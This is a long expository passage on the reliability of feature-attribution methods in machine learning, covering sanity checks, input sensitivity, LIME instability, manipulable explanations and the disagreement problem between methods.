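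Hedström and colleagues found that no method performed best on all four combinations of network and dataset, and that every method scored poorly in absolute terms. In some settings, a map of random scores ranked slightly above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. The researchers also rated the consistency of the tests themselves on a scale up to 1. Efficient MPRT scored between 0.55 and 0.74 and the original test between 0.52 and 0.69, so the revision improved consistency only a little.

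Every method they tried, including guided backpropagation, changed at least somewhat after a reset, so all of them passed the binary check that Binder and colleagues had recommended. Adebayo and colleagues had seen no change in guided backpropagation on their networks. A binary check therefore needs a threshold for how much change is enough, and no one has justified a particular number.

Researchers still use the weight test, often with some of the criticism in mind. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended it to networks that locate objects in a picture, and explanations for one such network, EfficientDet-D0, passed. *Playing the network backward* (2026) kept the cascading reset but left out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) called the test a complementary diagnostic and reported that the method SplitLRP barely responded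 to it. SplitLRP's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of VGG-16 were reset.

Two other studies from 2026 show that the verdict depends on the measure and on the depth of the reset. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests an image classifier with a built-in explanation map. After a full reset, the map's cosine similarity to the original was 0.963, which suggests a clear failure, but the most important tenth of its patches overlapped with the original tenth by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is close to 1 for any two smooth maps without negative values, even if they rank the patches quite differently. Integrated gradients, whose pictures had seemed not to change after a reset in 2018, had the lowest cosine similarity of the methods tested, at 0.628.

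*FedXCrop* (2026) used 40 images of apple plants to test a network that recognises crop diseases. The table gives the rank correlation between the original map and the map after each reset.

| Part of the network reset | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the next few blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

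The researchers concluded that SmoothGrad partly fails and warned readers to discount its good scores for locating diseased spots. Adebayo and colleagues had listed SmoothGrad among the methods that change substantially when the labels are random. These findings can both be right, because SmoothGrad on the apple images depended on the trained filters in the lower and middle layers and very little on the final step, where the network turns their output into a diagnosis. Binder and colleagues' argument implies that a faithful map might also change little at that stage. Grad-CAM changed much more, but it uses the weights of the final step directly to compute its map.

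None of the critics defends a method that ignores the model. Yona and Greenfeld agreed that nobody should debug a network with maps that do not depend on it. If a method's maps stay the same even on tasks where the trained network must rely on a different part of the image, that is enough to reject the method. Passing the randomization tests is much weaker evidence, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for researchers who report attributions, describes them as necessary but not sufficient. It is easy to build a useless method that passes. For example, a program could seed a random number generator with a network's weights and print the resulting noise as a saliency map. Any change to the weights would produce a completely different map, so the program would pass, but none of its maps would show why the network made its prediction.

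## Do explanations stay the same when the prediction does?

Randomization tests check that an explanation changes when the model does. Users also expect explanations to be alike when a model treats two inputs alike or when two models behave alike. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, imagine a doctor who uses a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy. If a second scan looks the same and gets the same diagnosis, but its map highlights different tissue, the doctor cannot know which map to follow. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, require more generally that similar inputs should not lead to substantially different explanations.

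The requirement has exceptions. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that first checks whether a feature is above or below 3. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features, so correct explanations of the two predictions should differ. Instability therefore counts most against a method when the model treats both inputs the same way.

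### Shifting the inputs by a constant

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed that an explanation can change when the model's predictions do not. For example, a single unit with weights (2, −1), no bias (constant term) and the input (1, 3) outputs 2 − 3 = −1, and gradient times input gives (2, −3). Adding 1 to both input values makes the input (2, 4) and raises the weighted sum by 1, so a bias of −1 brings the output back to −1. This correction works for every possible input, and the two models differ only in the zero point of their inputs, like thermometers in Celsius and kelvin. But gradient times input now gives (4, −4), so the two features seem to cancel out, whereas in the first model the second seemed to outweigh the first.

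Kindermans and colleagues did the same with a network that classified MNIST digits with 98.3% accuracy. One copy received pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, with the first-layer biases adjusted to offset the shift. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both copies, but gradient times input gave different ones. SmoothGrad's maps matched only when those of the method it averaged did.

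Integrated gradients gave different maps before and after the shift when the baseline was all zeros, but the same maps when the baseline used the darkest pixel value in the data. In the small example, if the lowest value is 0 before the shift and 1 after it, the input differs from the baseline by (1, 3) both times, and the attribution stays at (2, −3). This baseline also fails if the shift varies from pixel to pixel. Adding 1 to only the first input leaves the lowest value at 0, and the attribution becomes (4, −3). With an uneven shift, Kindermans and colleagues made a hand-drawn cat appear in the maps for a digit. Of the attribution methods they tried, only PatternAttribution, which Kindermans had helped to develop, gave the same maps under every shift.

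With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients compared the digit with a black image in the first encoding and a white one in the second, because zero stands for a different color in each. Both answers are correct, and a user who knows the baseline can tell them apart, so this failure is less serious than it looks. Kindermans and colleagues add that normalizing the data first would cancel the shifts they tried, though not every possible transformation. They worry more about sound and text, where a distortion would be harder to notice than a cat in an image. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes a similar problem with tables of data, where SHAP is sensitive to how a feature is represented and the user cannot tell a meaningful difference between explanations from an artefact.

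### Small changes to an image

Ghorbani and colleagues kept the network fixed and changed the image. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly, and made maps with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity for a reference input. First they moved every pixel value up or down at random by 8, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 255. The predicted labels stayed the same, but for all three methods, on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

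The visible change is smaller than that figure suggests. Gradient maps are speckled, so the top pixels can change while the map still highlights the same part of the photograph. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps, but changes designed to disturb the maps did alter it. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the highlighted region moved to a cloud above the truck, although the network still recognised the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

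The cause is the curvature of the model's output. A small change δ to the input x alters the gradient of the score S by approximately

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. In a linear model H is zero and the map is the same everywhere. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp bends, and the slope can jump from one piece to the next. For example, 3x₂ + ReLU(3x₁ − 3x₂) equals three times the larger of its two inputs. At (1.01, 1.00) the output is 3.03 and the gradient is (3, 0). At (1.00, 1.01) the output is again 3.03, but the gradient is (0, 3).

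Saliency maps for images are especially vulnerable to small input changes because images have so many pixels. If a unit's n weights are equal in size and form a vector of length 1, each weight has size 1/√n. Changing every pixel by ε, with all the changes pushing the unit's total in the same direction, then moves that total by ε√n, which is 10ε for 100 pixels and 100ε for 10,000. Consistent with this, Ghorbani and colleagues found that maps for the small CIFAR-10 images were more robust than those for ImageNet photographs.

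Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, turned the argument into a theorem. All inputs with the same output form a surface. They proved, for networks with a smoothed version of the ReLU, that the direction of the gradient changes between two points on the surface by at most

largest curvature × distance along the surface

Their remedy is to compute the map from a copy of the network that replaces each ReLU with the softplus function, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βu)), where u is the unit's input. Softplus rounds off the ReLU's sharp bend, and a smaller β makes it rounder. With β = 1, the two gradients in the example become (1.52, 1.48) and (1.48, 1.52), which are nearly the same. This takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each. But the map now describes the smoothed copy. It gives both inputs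 almost equal credit, although only the larger one affects the real network's output.

Ghorbani and colleagues blame the network, not the methods, because each map correctly gives the slope at its own input. That argument applies to gradients but not to every method. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that very slight noise could drastically change LIME and SHAP explanations even when the model was robust.

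### LIME's random samples

LIME can give two different explanations for the same prediction of the same model, because it fits its linear function to random variations of the input. Take the risk score from earlier, f = 2a + 3ab, and suppose a run draws only three of the four possible applicants: the one with both problems (score 5), the one with only missed payments (score 2) and the one with neither (score 0). The linear function fitted to these scores has the coefficients (2, 3). If the next run draws the applicant with only large debts (score 0) instead of the one with only missed payments, the coefficients are (5, 0). The complete set of four applicants gave (4, 2).

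A real model has too many combinations for any run to cover. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to tell malignant from benign breast tumours using 30 features. It was about 95% accurate. They ran LIME 100 times on one patient, with 1,000 variations per run, to find the five most important features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied.

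The results were worse for a neural network that predicted sepsis from 24 hourly readings of 25 measurements, which LIME treats as 600 features. Zhou and colleagues ran LIME 20 times on each of two patients and compared every pair of runs. Two runs named the same top feature only 37% of the time for one patient and 31% for the other. For longer lists, the researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of shared features by the number that appeared in either list. The top five features had an average overlap of 0.26 for the first patient and 0.18 for the second, where 0.25 means that two lists of five share two features.

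Zhou and colleagues' remedy, S-LIME, keeps drawing variations until the next feature's lead over its closest rival is statistically clear. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so if the lead is a third of what the test requires, S-LIME needs about nine times as many variations. With up to 100,000 variations, the overlap for the two sepsis patients rose to between 0.78 and 1. If two features matter equally, neither would ever gain a clear lead, so Zhou and colleagues limited the number of variations.

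There are easier ways to get a repeatable result. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) suggests fixing the random seed so the program draws the same variations each time. The error remains, however, since a different seed could still produce a different explanation. *OptiLIME* (2020) describes a variant that uses the training data instead of random variations. This variant is stable but may fit the model badly where there are few training examples. According to *Green LIME* (2025), instability was still the most frequent criticism of LIME. The paper also points out that many variations lie too far from the input to receive much weight.

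Some of the variation comes from LIME's settings, and larger samples do not remove it. *GLIME* (2023) changed the reference that LIME uses for missing parts of the input. The overlap between the top features chosen under different references stayed below 0.7, even with more than 2,000 variations of the input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) tested LIME on artificial data in which different features mattered in different regions. With its default settings, LIME often picked the features that separated the regions instead of those that mattered within them. In one region, sampling ten times closer to the input recovered the features that mattered there.

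Zhang and colleagues also found a case where LIME was stable. They trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 50 runs on each of two defendants, LIME consistently chose the same five features, including race and age. LIME's stability therefore depends on the model and the data. Kernel SHAP also samples at random, but *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found it generally more stable than LIME, in line with earlier studies.

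### Inputs that never occur in practice

A deeper weakness of both methods is that they can test the model on inputs unlike any real one. LIME changes features independently of one another, and Kernel SHAP combines some of the input's values with values from other records. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy. Changing one without the other can create records of pregnant men. The model has learned nothing about such people, so its output for them is weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

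Suppose that every real applicant with large debts has also missed payments, so an applicant with only large debts is imaginary. The original risk score gives this imaginary applicant 0. A second model gives the same applicant 4 and agrees with the first on everyone else. For an applicant with both problems, with the same baseline as before, the Shapley values for missed payments and large debts change from 3.5 and 1.5 to 1.5 and 3.5. LIME's attributions change from 4 and 2 to 1.33 and 3.33. Both methods now rank debts above missed payments, although the two models score every real applicant identically.

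Hooker and Mentch measured the effect for an older technique, permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across the data and records how much worse the predictions become. They simulated data with ten features whose true effects they knew. When two of the features had a correlation of 0.9, the technique ranked them above three others with the same true effect in random forests and neural networks, and often above a feature with a larger effect. It ranked all the features correctly in linear models, and in the flexible models when no features were correlated. The error thus occurs only when a flexible model is combined with correlated features, which Hooker and Mentch call very common. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes three replacements that reduce or eliminate the error.

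LIME's greyed-out photographs pose the same problem. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) collected a classifier's top labels for 100,000 of these altered pictures and found that a few classes dominated, chiefly jigsaw puzzles and mazes. An explanation of the label "dog" may therefore depend largely on how the classifier handles pictures that look like puzzles.

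The obvious remedy is to sample closer to the data. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) trains a generative model on the original table and uses the model to generate LIME's variations. The 2019 study of photographs introduced LIME-G, which fills the missing patches with generated content. When the number of patches increased from 50 to 150, LIME-G's maps changed much less than LIME's. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) instead measures how similar each artificial input is to real data and builds this measure into the explanation method.

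Realistic inputs do not make LIME more repeatable. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) explained each of 100 images ten times and measured how closely the patch rankings agreed, where 1 means complete agreement. Ordinary LIME scored 0.889, compared with 0.852 for LILI (a version with photorealistic filling) and 0.723 for LIME-G. The generative model can also make mistakes, which the user must separate from the classifier's. For tabular data, realistic sampling preserves the correlations between features, and researchers disagree about how SHAP should treat these correlations.

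### When the explainer has an interest in the result

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that decided only by race or gender, but LIME and SHAP attributed the decisions to harmless features. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that a company can mislead people without such deception. Engineers debugging their own model want to find its faults, whereas a bank that has to explain a refusal to an applicant who might sue would prefer an explanation that is hard to contest.

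A complicated model has no single true reason for a prediction, so the bank can look for an explanation that suits it. It chooses the model, the explanation method and its settings, and the reference data. For example, a bank that wanted to blame the applicant's debts for the risk score could use integrated gradients with a baseline applicant who has only missed payments. It could then attribute 0 to missed payments and 3 to debts without reporting anything false.

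The choice of model gives similar freedom. Using data on diabetes, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest that agreed on 94% of predictions. Even when the two models made the same prediction for a person, their SHAP explanations could differ. In another example, the researchers trained a breast cancer classifier with 96% accuracy and found it hard to tell its SHAP explanations from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. They illustrate both findings with individual cases and do not say how common such cases are. The two diabetes models may also have relied on different features, in which case their SHAP explanations should differ. But the bank could still defend either model by its accuracy and pick the one with the more convenient explanations.

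Bordt and colleagues think that an outside examiner who is able to check explanations does not need them. To check whether an explanation is related to the model at all, the examiner must be able to run the model on chosen inputs. With that access, the examiner can test for discrimination directly, for instance by comparing decisions for men and women. Even with the source code and training data, the examiner could not tell which of several plausible explanations was correct. Bordt and colleagues leave open how much an examiner can learn by running a model, and they accept that post-hoc explanations are useful where everyone shares the same goal.

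Several researchers have tried to limit the bank's freedom. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) proposes more careful sampling to defend against deliberate deception. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to reply directly to Bordt and colleagues. The bank first publishes a commitment that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each decision, it sends a zero-knowledge proof that it ran LIME correctly on that model, which discloses nothing more about the weights. The bank and the customer each contribute a random number to the sampling, so the bank cannot rerun LIME until it gets an explanation it likes. For neural networks and standard LIME, the proof took at most 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check.

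This rules out swapping models and tampering with LIME's output. But the bank can still choose a convenient model before it commits, and a correct run of LIME can still depend on unrealistic inputs.

Other researchers attach stability guarantees to explanations. Earlier guarantees required heavily smoothed classifiers and were often very conservative. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) offer probabilistic guarantees that work with any attribution method. They found that mild smoothing gave a better balance between stability and accuracy.

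Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, want the provider to state in plain language where an explanation holds. Two of them, Bordt and von Luxburg, also wrote the 2022 critique. On one of their sample cards, the advice to a rejected applicant is to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice remains valid for larger savings as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, but a new job or more dependants could change the decision. For SHAP, Günther and colleagues report how stable the attributions are. They can connect the attributions to the prediction only if the features do not interact strongly, unlike a and b in the risk score.

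A bank that writes its own cards has the same incentives as before, but an examiner can test its claims. If the bank promises on a card to lend to everyone who is like the applicant and has more than 100 marks in savings, a single refusal within the stated conditions proves the card wrong, whereas no such test can refute an attribution of (0, 3).

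## How often do explanation methods disagree, and what do users do about it?

A user who doubts an explanation can run a second method on the same prediction, but the two results often differ on which features are important. This is called the disagreement problem, and it can arise even when every method works correctly. For example, suppose the model is f = 2a + 1.5b² and the input is a = b = 1. The derivatives are 2 and 3b, so the plain gradient gives (2, 3) and ranks b first. Shapley values with a baseline of (0, 0) give (2, 1.5) and rank a first. With a baseline of (0.8, 0), a differs from its baseline by only 0.2, so the Shapley values are (0.4, 1.5) and b ranks first again.

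All three attributions are right. Close to the input, f rises faster with b than with a. Over the whole distance from 0 to 1, a adds more to f than b does, because 1.5b² rises slowly at first. If a starts at 0.8, the baseline already includes most of what a adds. A user who sees only the rankings cannot know that they differ for these reasons.

### Interviews and six measures

Krishna, Han and colleagues named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and financial services companies. Of these, 22 (88%) almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through the companies' explainable machine learning groups and related mailing lists, so the percentages describe daily users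 of these methods, not data scientists in general.

Most of the 25 interviewees looked only at the top five to ten features. They saw a disagreement if two explanations had different top features (21 people), gave a top feature opposite signs (19) or ranked the top features differently (18). Sixteen also checked the order of particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision. But 24 thought the numbers could not be compared across methods, since LIME reports the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP reports shares of a total.

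Krishna and colleagues therefore defined six measures that ignore the size of the attributions. The first four compare the k top features of each explanation, ranked by absolute value:

- Feature agreement is the share of the k features that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement is the share that appear in both lists at the same position.
- Sign agreement is the share that appear in both lists with the same sign.
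- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

The other two apply to any set of features the user chooses:

- Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

The gradient (2, 3) and the Shapley values (2, 1.5) can count as in perfect agreement or as exact opposites, depending on the measure. The gradient ranks b first and the Shapley values rank a first, so feature agreement is 0 if k = 1. If k = 2, both lists contain a and b with positive signs, so feature agreement and sign agreement are 1, but rank agreement and signed rank agreement are 0 because the order differs. The rank correlation is −1 and the pairwise rank agreement is 0.

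The scores also depend on the number of features. If a dataset has seven features, any two lists of five features share at least three. Two random rankings then have an average feature agreement of 5/7, or 0.71, and an average rank agreement of only 1/7, or 0.14.

### Disagreement in tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. For the methods that use random sampling, they took enough samples that adding more barely changed the explanations, so the random variation that Zhou and colleagues found in LIME should have little effect on their results.

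Their two tabular datasets were COMPAS, with seven features for each of 4,937 defendants, and German Credit, with 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. They trained four kinds of model on each: logistic regression, random forests, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. On the COMPAS neural network, ten of the 15 possible pairs of the six methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning the two rankings ran partly in opposite directions. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly with each other, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients, but neither method in the first pair agreed with either method in the second. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

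For text, the researchers used a network that sorted news sentences by topic with 91% accuracy. They compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, meaning that they put different words in at least nine of every ten positions. This was still better than random rankings, which would score about 0.02. The plain gradient and gradient times input did better on feature agreement, sharing 61% of their top words.

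Images produced both the highest and the lowest agreement between methods. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches of each photograph, shared 95% of their top patches and had a rank correlation of 0.90. The gradient methods scored single pixels, and the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement depends on the size of the image parts being scored. Pixel rankings can also exaggerate the difference between two maps, as they did in Ghorbani and colleagues' test with random noise.

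The researchers suspected that explanation methods disagree more when there are more features, so they tested further tables with up to 128 features. Disagreement did not change drastically, although LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much less with the other methods on the largest table.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, had already found that explanation methods agreed little about language models. They compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations to SHAP on 500 examples from each of five datasets. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.27, so two methods ordered about 64% of pairs the same way, where chance would give 50%. The average was 0.43 for a BiLSTM, an older type of network, but only 0.11 for DistilBERT,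 a smaller version of BERT. On film reviews, tau between LIME and integrated gradients was 0.65 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. This fits Krishna and colleagues' suspicion that methods disagree more about complex models.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME still ranked the features of a credit-risk model differently. It compared each feature's overall importance instead of single predictions. The two methods shared eight of their ten top features, but Kendall's tau for those eight was 0.43, meaning they ordered 20 of the 28 pairs the same way. With only eight features, agreement this high could easily arise by chance. LIME's top feature, owning a home, was only eleventh under SHAP. Whether the study confirms the disagreement problem depends on whether a lender needs to know which features matter or which one matters most.

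Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have reversed the decision, also disagree. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) examines 92,000 of them and reports very high disagreement. It warns that someone who can choose among several explanations can include or leave out whichever features they like.

### How users choose

Krishna and colleagues then ran an online study to find out what people do when explanations conflict. The 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, each saw five pairs of explanations for predictions of the COMPAS neural network. They judged 68% of the pairs to disagree mostly or completely. Krishna and colleagues write in the main text that they chose examples with various levels of agreement, but in an appendix they write that they picked the defendant for whom the two methods agreed most. If the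 appendix is right, participants would have seen more disagreement with typical defendants.

When two explanations disagreed, participants could rely on one of them or answer that it depended, which they did in 38% of cases. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in only 7.0%. Three reasons stood out:

- They considered one method better because of its theory or its paper (33%). One participant preferred integrated gradients because it "came after gradients and paper shows improvements".
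- One explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
- They considered LIME and SHAP better for tabular data (23%).

The second reason is worrying because these tools are meant to help find a model's mistakes. If a model relies on something absurd, a faithful explanation will look wrong, and a user who trusts intuition will discard it. The other two reasons do not depend on the prediction.

Of the 19 participants who used explanation methods in their work and answered the question, 14 said they saw disagreements there. Krishna and colleagues report that 12 of these 14 (86%) either resolved them with an arbitrary rule or had no solution. Seven had personal rules, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software, and five had no way to decide. The remaining two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. But faithfulness metrics can also contradict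 one another, as Tomsett and colleagues found for images, and *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* describes the same difficulty with tabular data.

*More Questions than Answers?* (2024) describes a real tool that classified files for cyber-security analysts. The developers showed the analysts both SHAP and LIME explanations, hoping that two methods would be more robust than one. Disagreement between the two was the developers' biggest challenge. It confused the analysts, and the developers think it can lead people to distrust the model itself.

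### Local approximations with different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain why methods disagree. They prove that eight methods, including all six in the study above, do what LIME was designed to do: they imitate the model around one input with a linear function g and report its coefficients. Each method picks the g that minimises

average of loss(f, g) over a neighbourhood of the input

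The neighbourhood is a set of altered inputs on which g should match the model f, and the loss measures the mismatch. Some methods match outputs and others match slopes.

| Method | Neighbourhood of the input | What g matches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The input plus vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus larger noise | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | The input scaled by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |
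| Integrated gradients | The input scaled by factors from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | The input with some features off, LIME's weights | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | The input with some features off, Shapley weights | Outputs |

In the example f = 2a + 1.5b², switching features on or off sets b to 1 or 0, where b² equals b. The function 2a + 1.5b therefore matches f on all four on/off inputs, and both LIME and Kernel SHAP return coefficients of 2 for a and 1.5 for b. If b rises from 1 to 1.1, f rises by 0.315. The gradient's coefficient of 3 predicts a rise of 0.3, while the Shapley coefficient of 1.5 predicts 0.15. If b falls from 1 to 0, f drops by 1.5, as the Shapley coefficient predicts, while the gradient predicts a drop of 3.

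Han and colleagues generalise this in what they call a no free lunch theorem. If every linear function has an error of at least d somewhere among the possible inputs, then every explanation, however well it fits its own neighbourhood, has an error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. If a and b range from 0 to 1, for instance, every linear function is off by at least 0.19 somewhere. If the model is itself linear, d is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. They conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile without first specifying a neighbourhood. But the neighbourhood where an explanation fails may not matter to anyone, so a user with a definite question can still have a best method.

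They illustrated the theorem with a neural network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. For 100 predictions, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should change the output very little. The methods that did best depended on how the features were altered. When they set the features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

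To help users choose a method, Han and colleagues propose testing whether it returns a linear model's weights when explaining that model. For features that can take any value, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad pass, while the other four methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. They therefore recommend gradients or SmoothGrad for such features (or modified versions of integrated gradients and gradient times input), and LIME or SHAP for on/off features. Many of the data scientists in the user study instead preferred LIME and SHAP for tabular data of any kind.

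But this rule favours one question over another. A feature's weight times its value correctly measures how much the feature adds to the total. Weights also depend on units. If a lender records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the weight on income becomes a thousand times larger and income may move to the top of the gradient's ranking, while weight times value stays the same.

### Two readings of disagreement

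If explanation methods are all meant to find the same truth, then when two disagree, at least one is wrong. Krishna and colleagues lean toward this view when they suggest that different methods may produce different false explanations of complex models. Another view is that the methods answer different questions and can all be right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes this view, arguing that the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) adds that comparing methods may be meaningless when their assumptions about explanation are fundamentally different.

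When two explanations are supposed to measure the same thing but disagree, at least one is wrong. This applies to repeated runs of Kernel SHAP on the same model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compares five such runs. On two datasets, the feature that ranked first on average also ranked first in 96% to 97% of individual results. On a third, GMSC, it ranked first in only 70%, or 80% with a better choice of reference data. Saliency maps that don't depend on the model's weights are also wrong, whatever the user wants to know.

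*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) supports the second reading by showing how to remove the disagreement without changing the model. It traces the disagreement to how methods divide the joint effects of several features and how they treat correlated features. It then splits the data into regions where these effects are small and explains each region separately. For the risk score f = 2a + 3ab, the methods divide the 3 joint points differently when all applicants are considered together. Among applicants with large debts, b is always 1 and the score is 5a, so LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all attribute 5 points to missed payments. But this answers a different question, because the applicant is now compared with someone who also has large debts.

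If every method answers a different question, however, users could excuse any disagreement by saying so. The excuse only works if they know which question they want answered, and few of Krishna and colleagues' participants justified their choices this way. One who did said the choice depended on whether they wanted to compare the case with "some baseline individual state" or to understand the model's immediate local behaviour. The Shapley values (2, 1.5) and the gradient (2, 3) differ in this way.

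*XALIGN* (2026) argues for using disagreement to understand the model better. In the example, the gap between 3 and 1.5 does show that the effect of b is curved. But the cyber-security analysts had no help working out what a gap meant, and disagreement only confused them.

### Training models so that explanations agree

*Why do explanations fail?* (2024) lists two ways to remove disagreement: combining several explanations and training models whose explanations agree. Combining explanations can produce a misleading score. For example, averaging (2, 3) and (2, 1.5) gives (2, 2.25), and 2.25 is wrong both for the effect of a small change in b and for the effect of removing b.

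Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, took the other route. While training a neural network, they rewarded it for agreement between its plain gradient and integrated gradients. In effect, the training minimises

(1 − λ) × prediction error − λ × (μ × rank correlation + (1 − μ) × ordinary correlation)

where λ sets how much agreement counts and μ divides the weight between the two correlations. (They print a plus sign before λ, which would reward disagreement.) They included both correlations because two explanations can have nearly the same scores but different rankings, or the same ranking but very different scores.

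They tested this on three tabular datasets. On California housing data, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods rose from 87% to 96% with λ = 0.5. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME also rose, from 56% to 79%, although neither was used in training. Accuracy fell, by less than two percentage points on an electricity dataset, but the networks stayed more accurate than linear models.

Schwarzschild and colleagues checked whether the explanations agreed only because they had become uninformative. They added columns of random numbers to the data, which a good model should ignore. On the electricity data, LIME put at least one random column among its top five features for 11.8% of predictions after ordinary training and 9.1% after training for agreement. Random explanations would do so more than 98% of the time. This rules out meaningless explanations, but it doesn't show that the ranking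 of the real features is faithful.

The training also made the networks more nearly linear, which may explain why agreement rose. If we replace 1.5b² with 1.5b in the example, the gradient and the Shapley values both become (2, 1.5). The two models give the same output when b is 0 or 1, but when b is 0.5, that term contributes 0.375 in the old model and 0.75 in the new one. The explanations agree because the model has changed. That change may be worthwhile for a developer who is free to choose a simpler model, but it doesn't help an examiner who has to explain the model a bank already uses. Linearity also doesn't fully explain the rise in agreement, since Schwarzschild and colleagues made networks more linear by penalising large weights too, and agreement hardly improved.

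### What agreement can prove

When explanation methods agree, the choice of method matters less in practice. If LIME, SHAP and the gradient all rank missed payments first, a lender can report that result without defending one method against the others. Schwarzschild and colleagues do not claim that agreement makes a model easier to interpret.

Two methods can agree and both be wrong, because they can share a weakness. LIME and Kernel SHAP both switch off parts of an image, so their high agreement on photographs would remain even if the altered images were nothing like real ones. Both also missed the bias in classifiers that Slack and colleagues built to deceive them. Neely and colleagues criticise researchers who treat agreement with established methods as evidence that a new method is faithful. They argue that without a known correct ranking, a correlation measures only how similar two rankings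 are, and many different rankings may be equally faithful. For example, if two words together reveal that one sentence contradicts another, there may be no correct way to rank them.

Even when explanation methods agree about one model, their explanation may not hold for other models trained for the same task. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different models that made the same predictions on 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the comparisons, the two models' top three features differed in at least one place, and in 8.0% they had none in common. The differences came from the models, not from sampling error. According to the paper, a fairness auditor may see sex among the top features of one model but not another, although both reach the same decision.

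SHAP rankings can differ even between models of the same type. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares the rankings from 50 models trained on breast tumour data. Perimeter and area, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98, swapped order in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. Each ranking may accurately describe its own model, but it would not tell a doctor which measurement matters for diagnosing cancer, even if every explanation method agreed.

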